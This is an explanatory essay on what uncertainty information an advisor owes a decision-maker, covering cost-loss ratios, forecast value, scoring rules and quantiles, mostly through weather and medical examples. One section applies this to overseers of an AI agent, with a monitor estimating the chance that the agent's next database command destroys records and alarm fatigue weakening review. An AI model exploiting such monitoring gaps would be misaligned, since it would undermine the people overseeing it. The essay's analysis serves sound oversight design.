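# What uncertainty information an AI advisor owes a human decision-maker

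## The decision-maker's problem and the forms a report can take

An advisor is any system that reports on something uncertain, such as a weather forecasting service, an AI assistant that answers questions, or a monitor, which scores another system's behaviour for signs of trouble and may raise an alarm. The decision-maker is the person who acts on the report and bears, or answers for, the consequences. Advisors usually hold more information than they pass on. One that reports a single number or a one-word warning may have a probability for every possible outcome. Decision theory, the study of choice among actions with uncertain results, provides a way to judge how much of that information to report, based on what the decision-maker would do with each version of the report and what losses would follow. Much of the theory comes from meteorology, where a standard example is a cold night.

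### One forecast, three managers

A road manager is deciding whether to salt the roads on a winter night. The expected overnight low is 35°F, and there is a 20% chance of 32°F or less, at which point untreated roads ice over. Salting costs $1,000. If the manager doesn't salt and the roads freeze, the penalty is $6,000. *Understanding clinical and non-clinical decisions under uncertainty* (Simianu, Grounds and colleagues, 2016) gave students and doctors a task with these figures, except that the chance of freezing in its sample forecast was 22%.

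Salting the roads costs $1,000 whatever the weather. Not salting costs nothing on a mild night and $6,000 on a freezing one, so with a 20% chance of freezing it costs $1,200 on average. The manager should therefore salt, even though the salt will be unnecessary on four out of five such nights.

The same arithmetic works for any numbers. Write C for the cost of protection, L for the loss it prevents and p for the probability of the event:

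- expected cost of acting: pC + (1 − p)C = C
- expected cost of not acting: pL + (1 − p) × 0 = pL

Acting is cheaper when pL is greater than C, or equivalently when **p > C/L**. This is the cost-loss rule, and C/L is the cost-loss ratio. For the road manager, the ratio is 1,000/6,000, or about 17%. At that probability the two choices cost the same. If C is larger than L, acting is never cheaper. An event can be worth protecting against even when its probability is well below 50%.

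Now suppose three managers read the same forecast. All pay $1,000 to salt, but a freeze would cost them different amounts.

| Roads | Loss from an untreated freeze | Cost-loss ratio | Expected cost without salt | Cheaper choice at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital approach | $20,000 | 0.05 | $4,000 | Salt |
| Town streets | $6,000 | 1/6 | $1,200 | Salt |
| Warehouse estate | $2,000 | 0.5 | $400 | Leave alone |

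If the report left out the 20% and gave only the expected low, which is three degrees above freezing, a manager who relied on it would not send out the salt. That is the right decision for the warehouse estate. On average, though, it costs the town $200 more than salting would, and the hospital $3,000 more.

They could learn to correct for this in part, say by salting whenever the expected low is under 38°F, but the same best guess of 35°F can come with very different chances of freezing. On a settled night, when forecasts are usually accurate to within a degree or two, a best guess of 35°F might mean a 2% chance of freezing, and then none of the three should salt.

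### What the advisor can report

The forecast is based on a predictive distribution, the probabilities that the advisor assigns to every possible outcome. Suppose this distribution is a bell curve centred on 35°F. A 20% chance of 32°F or less then implies a standard deviation of about 3.6°F. All the reports in the table below follow from this curve, but the recommendation also needs a cost-loss ratio.

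| Kind of report | What it is | On this night |
|---|---|---|
| Best guess | A single value, often the mean | 35°F |
| Quantile | The value that the outcome stays at or below with a stated probability; the median is the 50% quantile | 10% quantile: 30.4°F |
| Exceedance probability | The probability that the outcome crosses a stated limit | 20% chance of 32°F or less |
| Interval or prediction set | A range or list of possible answers, built to contain the true one with a stated average frequency | 30.4°F to 39.6°F, for 80% |
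| Recommendation | An action, without the probability behind it | "Salt tonight" |
| Full predictive distribution | A probability for every outcome | The whole curve |

Every entry except the last is a summary, a shorter report drawn from the distribution that omits some of its information. Which summary is suitable depends on the loss, but some of the omissions are already visible on this night.

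An advisor's "best guess" could be the mean, the median or the most likely value. These are equal on a bell curve, so the ambiguity doesn't matter there, but they can differ on a lopsided distribution. If a repair takes one day nine times in ten and thirty days otherwise, the median is one day and the mean is 3.9 days, a duration that never occurs.

A quantile and an exceedance probability both come from the same curve. For a quantile, the advisor fixes the probability and reports a temperature. Here, the 20% quantile is 32°F. For an exceedance probability, the advisor fixes the temperature and reports a probability. The cost-loss rule uses the exceedance probability, provided the advisor picked the right limit. A fruit grower in the same valley whose blossom survives down to 28°F can do little with the chance for 32°F. The grower needs the chance for 28°F, which is about 2.5%, and can get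 it only from the full curve or by asking a second question.

Intervals and prediction sets show how far off the best guess might be, but not how the probability is distributed within them. This omission matters most when there are few possible answers. If the manager asks for a set that contains the truth 90% of the time, and the only possible answers are "freeze" and "no freeze", the set for this night will ordinarily have to include both. The manager then learns only that the advisor cannot rule out either outcome, which does not help with the decision.

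A recommendation is the easiest report to follow, but it assumes a particular cost-loss ratio, as does a plain yes-or-no forecast. Carter (1972) points out in *Weather Forecasts, Users' Economic Expenses and Decision Strategies* that a forecaster who simply names the more likely outcome treats every user as having a ratio of 0.5. In the freezing-night example, that forecaster announces "no freeze", which suits only the warehouse estate. Wilks argues in *Probability Forecasting, Quantitative Decision Modeling, and the Economic Value of Forecasts* that such a forecaster is in effect making the decision without knowing anyone's economic situation.

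Recommendations can also be graded. The UK Met Office issues weather warnings in four colours, with advice to emergency responders that runs from "no severe weather" through "be aware" and "be prepared" to "take action". An advisor can also combine forms. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, gives the example of a flood forecast that includes a 20% chance of flooding and advice that evacuation is not necessary. A reader in ordinary circumstances can follow the advice, while one with a bedridden relative on the ground floor can use the number to decide otherwise.

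### Losses, base rates and calibration

C and L are a small case of a loss function, a rule that says how much each action costs under each outcome. The road manager's has four entries: two actions, two kinds of night. Economou, Stephenson and colleagues (2016), in *On the use of Bayesian decision theory for issuing natural hazard warnings*, write it as L(a, x), the loss from taking action a when x then happens. The general rule is to choose the action with the smallest expected loss:

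a* = the action a that minimises Σ L(a, x) p(x), summed over all outcomes x.

With two actions and two outcomes, this reduces to the cost-loss rule. With the Met Office's four colours and four levels of severity, the table has sixteen losses to fill in. Economou and colleagues call filling it in the hardest and most important part of the exercise, and they expect the losses to differ between the forecaster who issues a warning and the householder who receives it. The losses need not be financial. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, include human suffering in the loss when a governor is deciding whether to evacuate a city, though they accept that somebody must put a number on it.

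The simple rule relies on assumptions that often fail in real cases. One is that protection works completely. If salt prevents only half of the damage, the $1,000 buys $3,000 of protection, the threshold doubles to 1/3, and the town manager should no longer salt when the chance is 20%. The rule also minimises average cost over many nights, which is little help to a firm that a bad fortnight would bankrupt. Carter describes such an operator as protecting more often than the ratio alone would justify. Finally, the rule treats each night as separate, but today's decision can change tomorrow's. A builder who pours concrete before rain, for example, has to remove the ruined slab and try again. Wilks reports a model of lettuce irrigation over 62 days in which the chance of rain low enough to justify watering varies with the date, the soil moisture and the next day's forecast, so even a willing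 grower could not give an advisor a single threshold. If the decision-maker can wait for a later forecast, it also helps to know how much the forecast is likely to change in the meantime.

The base rate is how often the event happens overall. Suppose the roads freeze on one winter night in ten. Without a forecast, a manager can salt every night or never. Richardson's *Obtaining economic value from the EPS*, an article on the European weather centre's forecasts, shows that salting every night is cheaper if the cost-loss ratio is below the base rate, and never salting is cheaper otherwise. The hospital's manager, at 0.05, would salt every night, and the other two never would. Tonight's forecast of 20% changes only the town's decision, so only the town gains from it. This illustrates a remark by the meteorologist Allan Murphy, which Palmer and Richardson quote at the start of their article,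 that forecasts "possess no intrinsic value" and acquire it by influencing decisions.

Probabilities are calibrated when they match observed frequencies, so about 20% of the nights given a 20% chance of freezing should freeze. The cost-loss rule assumes calibration. If only one in ten of those nights froze, the town manager would be paying $1,000 each time to avoid an expected loss of $600. Wilks describes calibrated probabilities as ones that users can take at face value, and recalls a test from the meteorologist Edward Epstein, which asks whether a forecaster who puts the chance of rain at 1/3 would accept either side of a small bet at odds of two to one against. In 1966, before seeing any record of how the new American rain probabilities had performed, Epstein judged that a stated 50% might well mean anything from 20% to 80%. Calibration is not enough, however. An advisor that gave a 10%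 chance every night would be perfectly calibrated in this valley but would tell the managers nothing beyond the base rate.

### From forecasters to AI advisors

Meteorologists came to these questions early because they serve a public whose costs they cannot see. Wilks traces the modern form of the cost-loss problem to a 1950 paper by Thompson, and finds similar reasoning about yes-or-no forecasts in work by Ångström and Bilham, as far back as 1922. Gringorten also derived an equivalent model in 1950, and used it to argue that forecasting and deciding are separate jobs and that probabilities make it possible to separate them. The US Weather Bureau made the chance of rain an official nationwide forecast in 1965. Murphy then did much to connect the quality of such forecasts with their value to users, and in 1977 he defined what Wilks believes was the first score for the economic value of forecasts.

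The designer of an AI assistant is in the same position as those forecasters, but with more varied users and far more kinds of question. Suppose two people ask whether a software update is likely to break their system, and the assistant's probability is 3%. One runs a hobby website and can undo the update in a minute. The other runs a hospital's prescription records. "It should be fine" is a reasonable answer for the first person but a poor one for the second, and the designer chose that style of answer without knowing either of them. Asking users for their costs only partly helps, because they may not readily have the figures, as Richardson observes of forecast users. The hospital's administrator may still be able to tell that 3% is too high without being able to say what the threshold was.

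An overseer who supervises an AI system, for instance by approving, pausing or reviewing its actions, faces the same problem when the system's own conduct is uncertain. Suppose an AI agent is reorganising a company's customer database, and a monitor estimates a 2% chance that the agent's next command will destroy records. Pausing the agent while an engineer looks costs $200 in time and delay, and losing the records would cost $50,000. The cost-loss ratio is 0.004, well below the 2% chance of loss, so the overseer should pause and spend $200 to avoid an expected loss of $1,000. If the agent is instead working on a test copy that costs $400 to rebuild, the ratio is 0.5 and pausing is not worthwhile. A monitor that raised an alarm only when harm was more likely than not would raise no alarm in either case, even though the overseer should pause in the first.

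Low thresholds produce false alarms even when the monitor works perfectly. In *The boy who cried wolf*, Roulston and Smith value an hour of six villagers' time at $60 and three sheep at $600. The ratio is 0.1, so the boy should call at a 10% chance of a wolf, and up to nine in ten of his calls could be false without anyone having made a mistake. At the database overseer's ratio, up to 249 in 250 alarms could be false.

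The analogy with road salt is weaker at those numbers. An engineer who has looked at two hundred harmless commands may approve the next one without scrutiny, and if review catches only half of the bad commands, the threshold doubles to 0.008. Pauses also compete for the same engineer's time, so each becomes more burdensome as their number grows. The overseer also cannot compare a monitor's suspicion score of 7 out of 10 with the 0.004 threshold until someone has checked how often commands with that score turned out to be harmful, because the score is not a probability. Checking is slow when harmful commands are this rare. Among 1,000 commands that a monitor rated at 0.4%, an overseer would expect four incidents if the rating were accurate and two if the true risk were half as large, and could not confidently tell the two cases apart.

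## What a forecast is worth to users with different costs

A manager can use the cost-loss rule to decide what to do on a single night. Judging the forecaster requires comparing three total costs over many nights: the cost of following the forecast, the cost of relying on the base rate alone, and the cost with perfect foresight. Relative economic value is the saving from using the forecast instead of the base rate, as a share of the saving that perfect foresight would have brought. Two managers who receive identical forecasts can get very different values from them.

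### The bill for a yes/no warning

Suppose the forecaster in the road managers' valley either issues a warning or does not each evening. Over 1,000 winter nights, the roads freeze on 100. The forecaster warns before 70 of those freezes and misses 30, and warns on 90 of the 900 mild nights. The base rate s is 0.1. The hit rate H, the share of freezes that had a warning, is 0.7. The false-alarm rate F, the share of mild nights that had a warning, is 0.1.

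The town manager pays $1,000 to salt the roads for a night and loses $6,000 in each untreated freeze. Following the forecast, the manager spends $160,000 on salt after the 160 warnings and loses $180,000 in the 30 missed freezes, for a total of $340,000. Without a forecast, the cheaper policy is never to salt, which costs $600,000. With perfect foresight, the manager would salt on only the 100 freezing nights and pay $100,000. The warnings therefore save $260,000 out of a possible $500,000, so their relative economic value to the town is 0.52.

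To get a formula for any user, divide every expense by the loss L. Salting then costs a, the cost-loss ratio, and an untreated freeze costs 1. The average expense per night is:

- with the base rate only: min(a, s), the cheaper of always and never salting
- with perfect foresight: s·a
- with the warning: H·s·a for hits, plus F·(1 − s)·a for false alarms, plus (1 − H)·s for misses

The value V is the saving from the warning divided by the largest possible saving:

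**V = [min(a, s) − F·a(1 − s) + H·s(1 − a) − s] / [min(a, s) − s·a]**

Richardson derives the formula this way in *Predictability and economic value*. A value of 1 means the forecast is as good as perfect foresight for that user, and 0 means it is no better than the base rate. A user with a negative value would save money by ignoring the forecast. Plotting V against a gives the value curve. The table shows six points on this curve for managers who all pay $1,000 to salt.

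| Loss from an untreated freeze | Ratio a | Base rate only ($ thousand) | With the warning | Perfect foresight | Value V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 0.02 | 1,000 | 1,660 | 100 | −0.73 |
| $20,000 (hospital approach) | 0.05 | 1,000 | 760 | 100 | 0.27 |
| $10,000 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 460 | 100 | 0.60 |
| $6,000 (town streets) | 1/6 | 600 | 340 | 100 | 0.52 |
| $3,333 | 0.3 | 333 | 260 | 100 | 0.31 |
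| $2,000 (warehouse estate) | 0.5 | 200 | 220 | 100 | −0.20 |

The peak is at a = s, where the ratio equals the base rate. This follows from how the formula depends on k = s(1 − a) / [a(1 − s)], which falls steadily as a rises and equals 1 when a = s. For users below the base rate, the formula simplifies to V = 1 − F − (1 − H)·k, which grows as k falls. For users above it, V = H − F/k, which shrinks as k falls. At k = 1 both expressions equal H − F, or 0.6 here. A user at the peak pays the same for always salting as for never salting, so the base rate doesn't help them choose and a forecast has the most to add. Meteorologists also use H − F, called the Peirce score, as a measure of skill, but Richardson cautions that it gives only the greatest value any user could get.

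The chance of a freeze after each kind of forecast explains the two ends of the curve. It is 70 in 160, or 44%, after a warning and 30 in 840, or 3.6%, after an evening without one. A manager whose ratio lies between those figures should salt only after a warning. The manager with $50,000 at stake should salt even without a warning, because 3.6% is above that manager's ratio of 0.02, and the warehouse manager should not salt even after one. Both lose money by salting only when warned. The forecaster's threshold for issuing a warning suits some users and harms those whose ratios are far from it, and users can't tell what the threshold was from whether a warning was issued.

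A forecaster can have a good record and still be of modest use to a particular client. *Relative Economic Value (REV)*, a tutorial for the forecast-checking package scores, reworks a study by Thornes of a stretch of British motorway over 77 nights in the winter of 1995–96. Gritting cost £20,000 a night and an untreated frost cost £160,000, a cost–loss ratio of 0.125. The forecaster caught 29 of 33 frosts and gave six false alarms, so the hit rate minus the false alarm rate (H − F) was 0.74. But frost came on 43% of the nights, far above the operator's ratio. The operator's bill was £1.34 million with the forecasts, against £1.54 million for gritting every night and £0.66 million with perfect foresight, so the forecasts delivered only 23% of the possible saving (V = 0.23). The four missed frosts made up nearly half the bill, so this operator needed a forecaster who warned more readily.

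### Letting each user choose the threshold

Suppose the valley forecaster's warnings are based on a calibrated probability that takes four values. On 600 of the 1,000 nights the chance of freezing is 1%, on 240 it is 10%, on 100 it is 25% and on 60 it is 75%. These add up to the same 100 freezes. The forecaster has been warning at 25% and above, which gives the 160 warnings and 70 hits. A more cautious forecaster could warn at 10% and above, and a more reluctant one only at 75%. The table shows the value of each policy, and the value of publishing the probability and having users apply their own ratios as thresholds.

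| Ratio a | Warning at 10% or more | Warning at 25% or more | Warning at 75% | Probability, own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.33 | −0.73 | −2.01 | 0.33 |
| 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.27 | −0.18 | 0.53 |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| 1/6 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| 0.3 | −0.37 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | −2.12 | −0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Each warning policy has its own curve, and each policy harms some users. The last column is the upper envelope of these curves, the highest value at each ratio. It never falls below zero, because users whose ratio is below every stated probability always act, users whose ratio is above every stated probability never act, and both make the same choice they would have made from the base rate alone.

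Completely reliable (calibrated) probabilities are worth at least as much as yes/no forecasts, and at least as much as the base rate, at every cost-loss ratio. Murphy gave this general result in 1977 with "more" instead of "at least as much", but the weaker wording is safer because the town manager in the table gains nothing from the probabilities that the 25% warning did not already provide. On nights with a calibrated chance q, the cheaper action costs the smaller of a and q. A warning groups nights with different chances and leads to the same action on all of them, which can match the cheaper action on each kind of night but never beat it.

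The argument depends on the warning and the probability coming from the same information. A competent yes/no forecaster easily beats one who repeats the base rate every night, however well calibrated. NOAA's *Economic Value of Weather Forecasts* describes a fairer comparison by the American weather service. The service compared one high-resolution forecast with an ensemble of 14 coarser ones that took similar computing power, and used the share of the 14 that predicted an event as its probability. One day ahead, the single forecast was more useful to users with ratios between 0.2 and 0.5, and the ensemble was more useful to most others. From three days ahead, the ensemble was worth more to all users. Richardson found the same for European forecasts of rain five days ahead in the winter of 2001–02. A single forecast was worth up to 40% of perfect foresight to users with ratios near 0.3 and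 nothing to those below 0.2 or above 0.6, while the ensemble's probabilities helped all users more and were useful to a much wider range of them.

The probabilities must also be calibrated. Suppose the valley forecaster gives a 15% chance on nights when the chance is really 25%. The town manager, whose threshold is 16.7%, leaves the roads unsalted on those nights, and the forecast's value falls to 0.42. The plain warning at 25% was worth 0.52, so the town would have done better with that. But only users with ratios between 15% and 25% are worse off, because everyone else takes the same action under either figure. This may be why Murphy, who examined both hypothetical and real forecasts, found that probabilities kept their advantage for most if not all ratios even when they were moderately unreliable.

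Published value curves often overstate what forecasts are worth to users. An analyst usually finds the threshold that would have given each user the best result over the whole record, and plots that result. Laugesen, Thyer and colleagues (2023), in *Flexible forecast value metric suitable for a wide range of decisions*, object that nobody can choose a threshold in hindsight, so the curve shows the most that users could have obtained. In the scores tutorial's invented set of frost probabilities, a user with a ratio of 0.3 who acts at 30% gets a value of 0.51, while the best threshold in hindsight gives 0.65, because frost came on four of the seven nights labelled 25%. With well-calibrated forecasts the gap can be small. When Laugesen and colleagues tested river forecasts that statisticians had corrected for reliability, users who acted at their own ratios came close to the maximum across the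 whole range of ratios.

### One score for many users

A designer choosing between two advisors will usually want a single score for each, which requires averaging over users. The Brier score is one such average, although few people who use it think of it that way. It is the mean of (y − p)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not.

To see the connection, take a user with ratio a who acts whenever p is at least a, and call the expense above perfect foresight the user's regret. If the event does not happen, a user who acted has wasted a. If it does happen, a user who did not act has lost 1 where protection would have cost a, so the regret is 1 − a. Now spread users evenly over all ratios from 0 to 1 and add up:

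- when y = 0, everyone with a ratio up to p acted, and the total regret is ∫₀ᵖ a da = p²/2
- when y = 1, everyone with a ratio above p failed to act, and the total is ∫ₚ¹ (1 − a) da = (1 − p)²/2

Both results equal (y − p)²/2, so the average regret is half the Brier score. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, trace the result to work by Shuford and colleagues in 1966, though their printed version omits the factor of 1/2. The Brier skill score compares a forecaster's Brier score with that of the base rate, so it equals the total saving of these evenly spread users divided by the most they could have saved. It is 0.36 for the valley's four-valued probabilities.

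Assuming that users' ratios are evenly spaced is a strong assumption, because it puts half of all users above 0.5, where protection costs more than half of what it saves. The few real ratios that Richardson could collect are nearly all small: 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading aircraft fuel and 0.125 for gritting roads. For a rare event, this mismatch between assumed and real ratios can hide most of a forecast's usefulness. European forecasts of more than 20 mm of rain in a day, which had a base rate of 0.02, seemed nearly worthless with a Brier skill score of 0.06, but their value to the users who benefited most was about 0.6. Nearly all the benefit went to users with low ratios, who make up only a small share of an evenly spaced population.

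The calculation also assumes that every user has the same L. This assumption fails for the three road managers too, who have the same C but different values of L. The hospital has ten times as many dollars at stake as the warehouse, but the Brier score gives them equal weight.

Other common scores also imply a particular mix of users. Accuracy, the share of yes/no answers that are right, treats every user as having a ratio of 0.5. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2024, and found that more than half of those on yes/no classification at two of the conferences reported accuracy, while fewer than 15% used the Brier score or a similar one. The logarithmic score, which penalizes a forecaster by −log of the probability given to what happened, weights each user's regret by 1/[a(1 − a)] and so gives much more weight to users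 with ratios near 0 and 1. That may suit an advisor on rare disasters. The area under the ROC curve is a popular measure of how well a system ranks cases. When an analyst uses it for separate yes/no decisions, the weight on each ratio depends on how often the system gives that probability, so the system's own forecasts determine how much a missed cancer matters relative to a false alarm.

Averaging only over ratios that real users might have is a sensible repair, and Flores and colleagues provide a formula for it. If the plausible ratios run from l to u, move every probability outside that range to the nearer end, and call the result p′. Do the same to the outcomes, so that 0 becomes l and 1 becomes u, and call them y′. The average regret over the range is then

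[mean of (y − p′)² − mean of (y − y′)²] / 2(u − l).

Doctors disagree about how high a woman's risk of breast cancer should be before she is offered the preventive drug tamoxifen. An older standard puts the threshold at 1.66%, a US task force recommends 3%, and others use 2%. Researchers compared four models that predict this risk. Three had the same Brier score, 0.0263, and the fourth, tuned to a 2% threshold, scored a much worse 0.0415. For thresholds between 1.66% and 3%, however, the tuned model's score was about 18% better than the others'. A hospital that chose by the ordinary Brier score would therefore have rejected the best of the four models for deciding whom to offer tamoxifen.

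### Decision curves in medicine

Medical statisticians reached much the same method by another route. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* credits Vickers and Elkin, who in 2006 wanted something more informative about clinical value than the usual statistical measures and less unwieldy than a full analysis of every cost. They begin with the threshold probability t, the lowest risk at which a doctor or patient would choose treatment. A threshold of 10% implies a willingness to treat nine people unnecessarily for each one who needs it. The net benefit of a model is the share of people it correctly sends for treatment, minus a charge for those it sends needlessly:

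net benefit = H·s − F·(1 − s)·t/(1 − t)

A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold t, alongside the lines for treating everyone and treating no one. At the town's threshold of 1/6, the valley warning has a net benefit of 0.07 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.052. Treating no one has a net benefit of 0, and treating everyone has −0.08. A perfect forecast would have a net benefit of 0.1, the base rate, so the warning provides 52% of the possible gain over the better default. This matches the relative economic value of 0.52 calculated earlier. The two measures agree in this way for every user because relative economic value is net benefit rescaled so that the better default is 0 and a perfect forecast is 1.

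The method is useful when simpler measures conflict. *Decision curve analysis*, an article on testing whether differences in net benefit are real, gives the example of two models of prostate cancer risk. One ranked patients better, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.67 against 0.61, but its probabilities were somewhat miscalibrated. A urologist can't tell from these facts which model to use, but net benefit combines ranking and calibration at the threshold the urologist cares about.

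Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025) prove in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* that at any single threshold, net benefit and the regret behind the Brier score always rank the same model higher. Their rankings can differ when each is averaged over thresholds. The Brier average holds L fixed, as above, while an average of net benefit holds L − C fixed, so a correctly treated patient gains the same amount whatever the threshold. Millard and colleagues doubt that either quantity is generally fixed. Younger men tend to have a lower threshold for a prostate biopsy because they have more years of life to gain and less risk of complications, so the costs of both kinds of error vary between patients. Averaging is unnecessary if one model is better at every relevant threshold, but otherwise somebody has to supply the actual costs.

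### Risk aversion and graded actions

So far, every user has minimised average expense and chosen between only two actions. Richardson shows that the same formulas still hold if expense is replaced by utility, a measure of how good or bad each outcome is for the user. If paying nothing has a utility of 1 and suffering the full loss has a utility of 0, the user should act when the probability exceeds 1 minus the utility of paying for protection. The cautious operators Carter describes see that payment as small compared with the loss, so their threshold is below C/L.

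How far the threshold falls depends on how risk-averse the person is. Laugesen and colleagues use a standard curve in which the pain of a cost x, measured as a fraction of L, grows as e^(Ax). The threshold then becomes (e^(Aa) − 1)/(e^A − 1). For a moderately risk-averse town manager, with A = 1, it drops from 16.7% to 10.6%. In the valley example, this manager still salts at 25% and not at 10%, so the decisions don't change. For a highly risk-averse manager, with A = 5, the threshold is 0.9%. That manager salts every night, even at a 1% chance, so the forecast has no value. An advisor who knows C and L exactly therefore still can't work out a manager's threshold without knowing how risk-averse the manager is.

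Many actions also come in degrees. A dam operator can release a little water or a lot, and the damage from a flood depends on its height. Laugesen and colleagues therefore let the user decide how much to spend on protection. Each dollar spent prevents 1/a dollars of damage, until there is no damage left to prevent. Before each event, the user picks the spending with the highest expected utility under the whole predictive distribution. Afterwards, the analyst calculates the utility of the actual outcome and compares it with what the base rate and perfect foresight would have given, as in the formula for V. The new measure, relative utility value, equals V if the user is risk-neutral, the forecast is yes/no, the damage is all-or-nothing, protection is complete, and the base rate is the point of comparison.

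They applied it to forecasts for Biggara, a gauging station on the Murray River in Australia, covering up to 30 days ahead in the years 1991 to 2012. For users with ratios above 0.6, forecasts for the second week had negative value when the decision depended only on whether the river would exceed a single level. The same forecasts had positive value when users could grade their spending, either over five classes of flow or continuously. An analyst who used the yes/no model for a graded decision would have told those users to ignore a forecast that could help them. Risk aversion made little difference to the value of forecasts for ordinary high flows, but for decisions about roughly the highest 2% of flows, risk-averse users gained more from the forecast than risk-neutral users did. These results come from one site and an assumed damage curve, so the figures may not apply to other rivers,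 but they show that the yes/no model can undervalue forecasts for graded decisions.

### Users who stop responding

The standard model also assumes that people keep acting on warnings however often nothing happens. In the valley, F is only 10%, but 90 of the 160 warnings, or 56%, come before a mild night, and that second figure is the one users notice. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, work out what a forecaster should do if compliance falls as false alarms increase. Let w be the probability at which the forecaster warns and q the chance that a user obeys. If forecast probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average expense, as a fraction of L, is

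½ + q·a(1 − w) − q(1 − w²)/2.

When q is constant, the expense is lowest at w = a, which is the ordinary cost-loss rule. Suppose instead that q = w, so that users obey half the time if warnings begin at 50% and only 1% of the time if they begin at 1%. For a user with a very small ratio, the best threshold is then 1/√3, or about 58%. Roulston and Smith note that the UK Met Office used 60% for its early warnings of severe weather, which looks far too high under the ordinary rule.

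More tolerant users need a smaller correction. If q = w^0.2 and the ratio is 0.01, the best threshold is about 30%, thirty times the ratio. Raising the threshold from 1% to 30% lifts compliance from about 40% to 79% and cuts the average expense by more than half, even though the forecaster no longer warns about many real risks. The gain falls to less than 5% when confident forecasts are rare and users are very intolerant, because few warnings would persuade them anyway.

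Roulston and Smith conclude that a forecaster who issues yes/no warnings is guessing both users' costs and their tolerance for false alarms, and should publish probabilities unless willing to state and defend both guesses. Their curves for how false alarms affect compliance are assumptions, and they describe the real relationship as poorly understood, though laboratory experiments have since tested how people react to false alarms. Publishing probabilities may not stop users from losing patience, because a user who rightly acts at a 1% chance will usually have acted unnecessarily, even if they chose that threshold themselves.

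Short experience can also discourage users because V is a long-run average. *Exploring constraints on the realised value of a forecast-based climate service* (2019) notes that results over a limited period can differ significantly from that average. The hospital's manager gets a value of 0.27 from the valley warnings over 1,000 nights. In one winter of 100 nights with ten freezes and nine false alarms, the forecaster would normally miss three freezes, and the manager would pay $76,000, compared with $100,000 for salting every night. With five misses, the manager would pay $114,000. If misses are independent, five or more will occur in about 15% of such winters, and a manager who judged the forecaster on one of them would give up warnings that save money in the long run.

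### Unknown costs

All of this requires a cost-loss ratio, which hardly anyone has published. The scores tutorial describes real cost-loss information as "nearly non-existent", partly because companies and governments consider it sensitive, and partly because the costs are hard to pin down. The costs of salting roads, for instance, include corroded vehicles, runoff into streams and the expense of monitoring forecasts. Laugesen and colleagues knew of no published study of real decisions in which users set their thresholds equal to their cost-loss ratios. The arithmetic behind the value curve is well established, but there is little direct evidence of how much money real users have saved by following it.

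Users may not need to know their exact ratio. In the valley, every manager with a ratio between 10% and 25% should salt on the same nights, so the town manager could be wrong about the cost of a freeze by thousands of dollars and still make the same decision. Richardson suggests asking people to choose between a guaranteed outcome and a gamble on the best and worst ones, which can reveal their threshold without asking them to put a price on a road accident. When that is impractical, a plausible range of ratios is often enough to choose between two advisors, as the tamoxifen example shows.

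## Which summary is enough for which decision

The value curves above apply to forecasts of a single event, such as a freeze. Most things people ask an advisor about, such as temperature, delay or cost, can take many values. For these, the decision-maker's loss function determines which summary the advisor should report.

### From the loss to the number

Suppose an estimate x of an outcome Y costs (x − Y)², so that an error twice as large is four times as bad. If μ is the mean of the predictive distribution, the expected cost is

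E(x − Y)² = (x − μ)² + variance of Y.

The choice of x does not affect the variance, so the best report is x = μ. A user with this loss needs only the mean.

A shop that orders stock before it knows the demand has a different loss. Each unit it runs short costs u in lost profit, and each unit left over costs o. Consider adding one more unit to an order of q. The extra unit saves u if demand turns out to be above q and wastes o otherwise. The shop should keep adding units as long as u × P(Y > q) is greater than o × P(Y ≤ q), which means stopping where

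**P(Y ≤ q) = u/(u + o).**

The best order is therefore the quantile whose level is the shortage cost divided by the sum of the shortage and surplus costs. *AIM-Bench* (2025), a test of language models as inventory managers, calls this level the critical ratio. When the two costs are equal, the level is 50%, so the best order is the median, which also minimises the average absolute error.

The quantile a decision-maker needs can change while the demand forecast stays the same. *Omnipredictors for regression and the approximate rank of convex functions* (Gopalan, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2024) describes a retailer who sells an item for $1 and buys it at a wholesale price c that changes from day to day. A lost sale costs 1 − c and a leftover unit costs c, so the retailer needs the quantile of demand at level 1 − c. That is the 75% quantile when c is 25 cents and the 40% quantile when c is 60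 cents.

For a yes/no action tied to a limit, the cost-loss rule uses the exceedance probability, but a quantile gives the same decision. The probability that Y exceeds the limit is greater than a user's cost-loss ratio a exactly when the quantile at level 1 − a is above the limit. For an event like freezing, which happens at or below a limit, the user should act when the quantile at level a is below that limit. On the road managers' night, the hospital's 5% quantile is 29.1°F, the town's 16.7% quantile is 31.6°F and the warehouse's 50% quantile is 35°F. The first two are below 32°F, so the hospital and the town should salt, as before.

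An exceedance probability works for everyone who has the same limit, even if their costs differ, while a quantile works for everyone who has the same cost-loss ratio, even if their limits differ. For example, a fruit grower with the town's ratio of 1/6 can use the town's quantile of 31.6°F, and should leave the orchard unprotected because the blossom survives down to 28°F.

### One skewed loss and four users

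A firm about to move its customer records to a new system asks an advisor how much business it could lose. The loss, in thousands of dollars, will be 0 with probability 0.60, 10 with probability 0.32 and 200 with probability 0.08. The table compares this with a loss that is certain to be 19.2.

| Report | Uncertain loss | Certain loss | A user who needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 19.2 | 19.2 | An insurer with many such clients |
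| Median | 0 | 19.2 | A manager for whom a reserve $1 too large is as bad as one $1 too small |
| 90% quantile | 10 | 19.2 | A manager for whom a shortfall is nine times as costly as a surplus |
| Chance of exceeding 100 | 8% | 0% | An owner whom a loss above 100 would bankrupt |

The insurer needs only the mean. Over 1,000 independent moves, the average claim will usually be within about 2 of 19.2, and the premium has to cover that average.

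The two managers must set money aside before the move, which is the stocking problem with cash instead of goods. The first should reserve nothing and the second 10. A reserve of 10 is right for anyone whose shortage cost is between 1.5 and 11.5 times the surplus cost. Above 11.5 times, the best reserve jumps to 200, but the 90% quantile does not show this.

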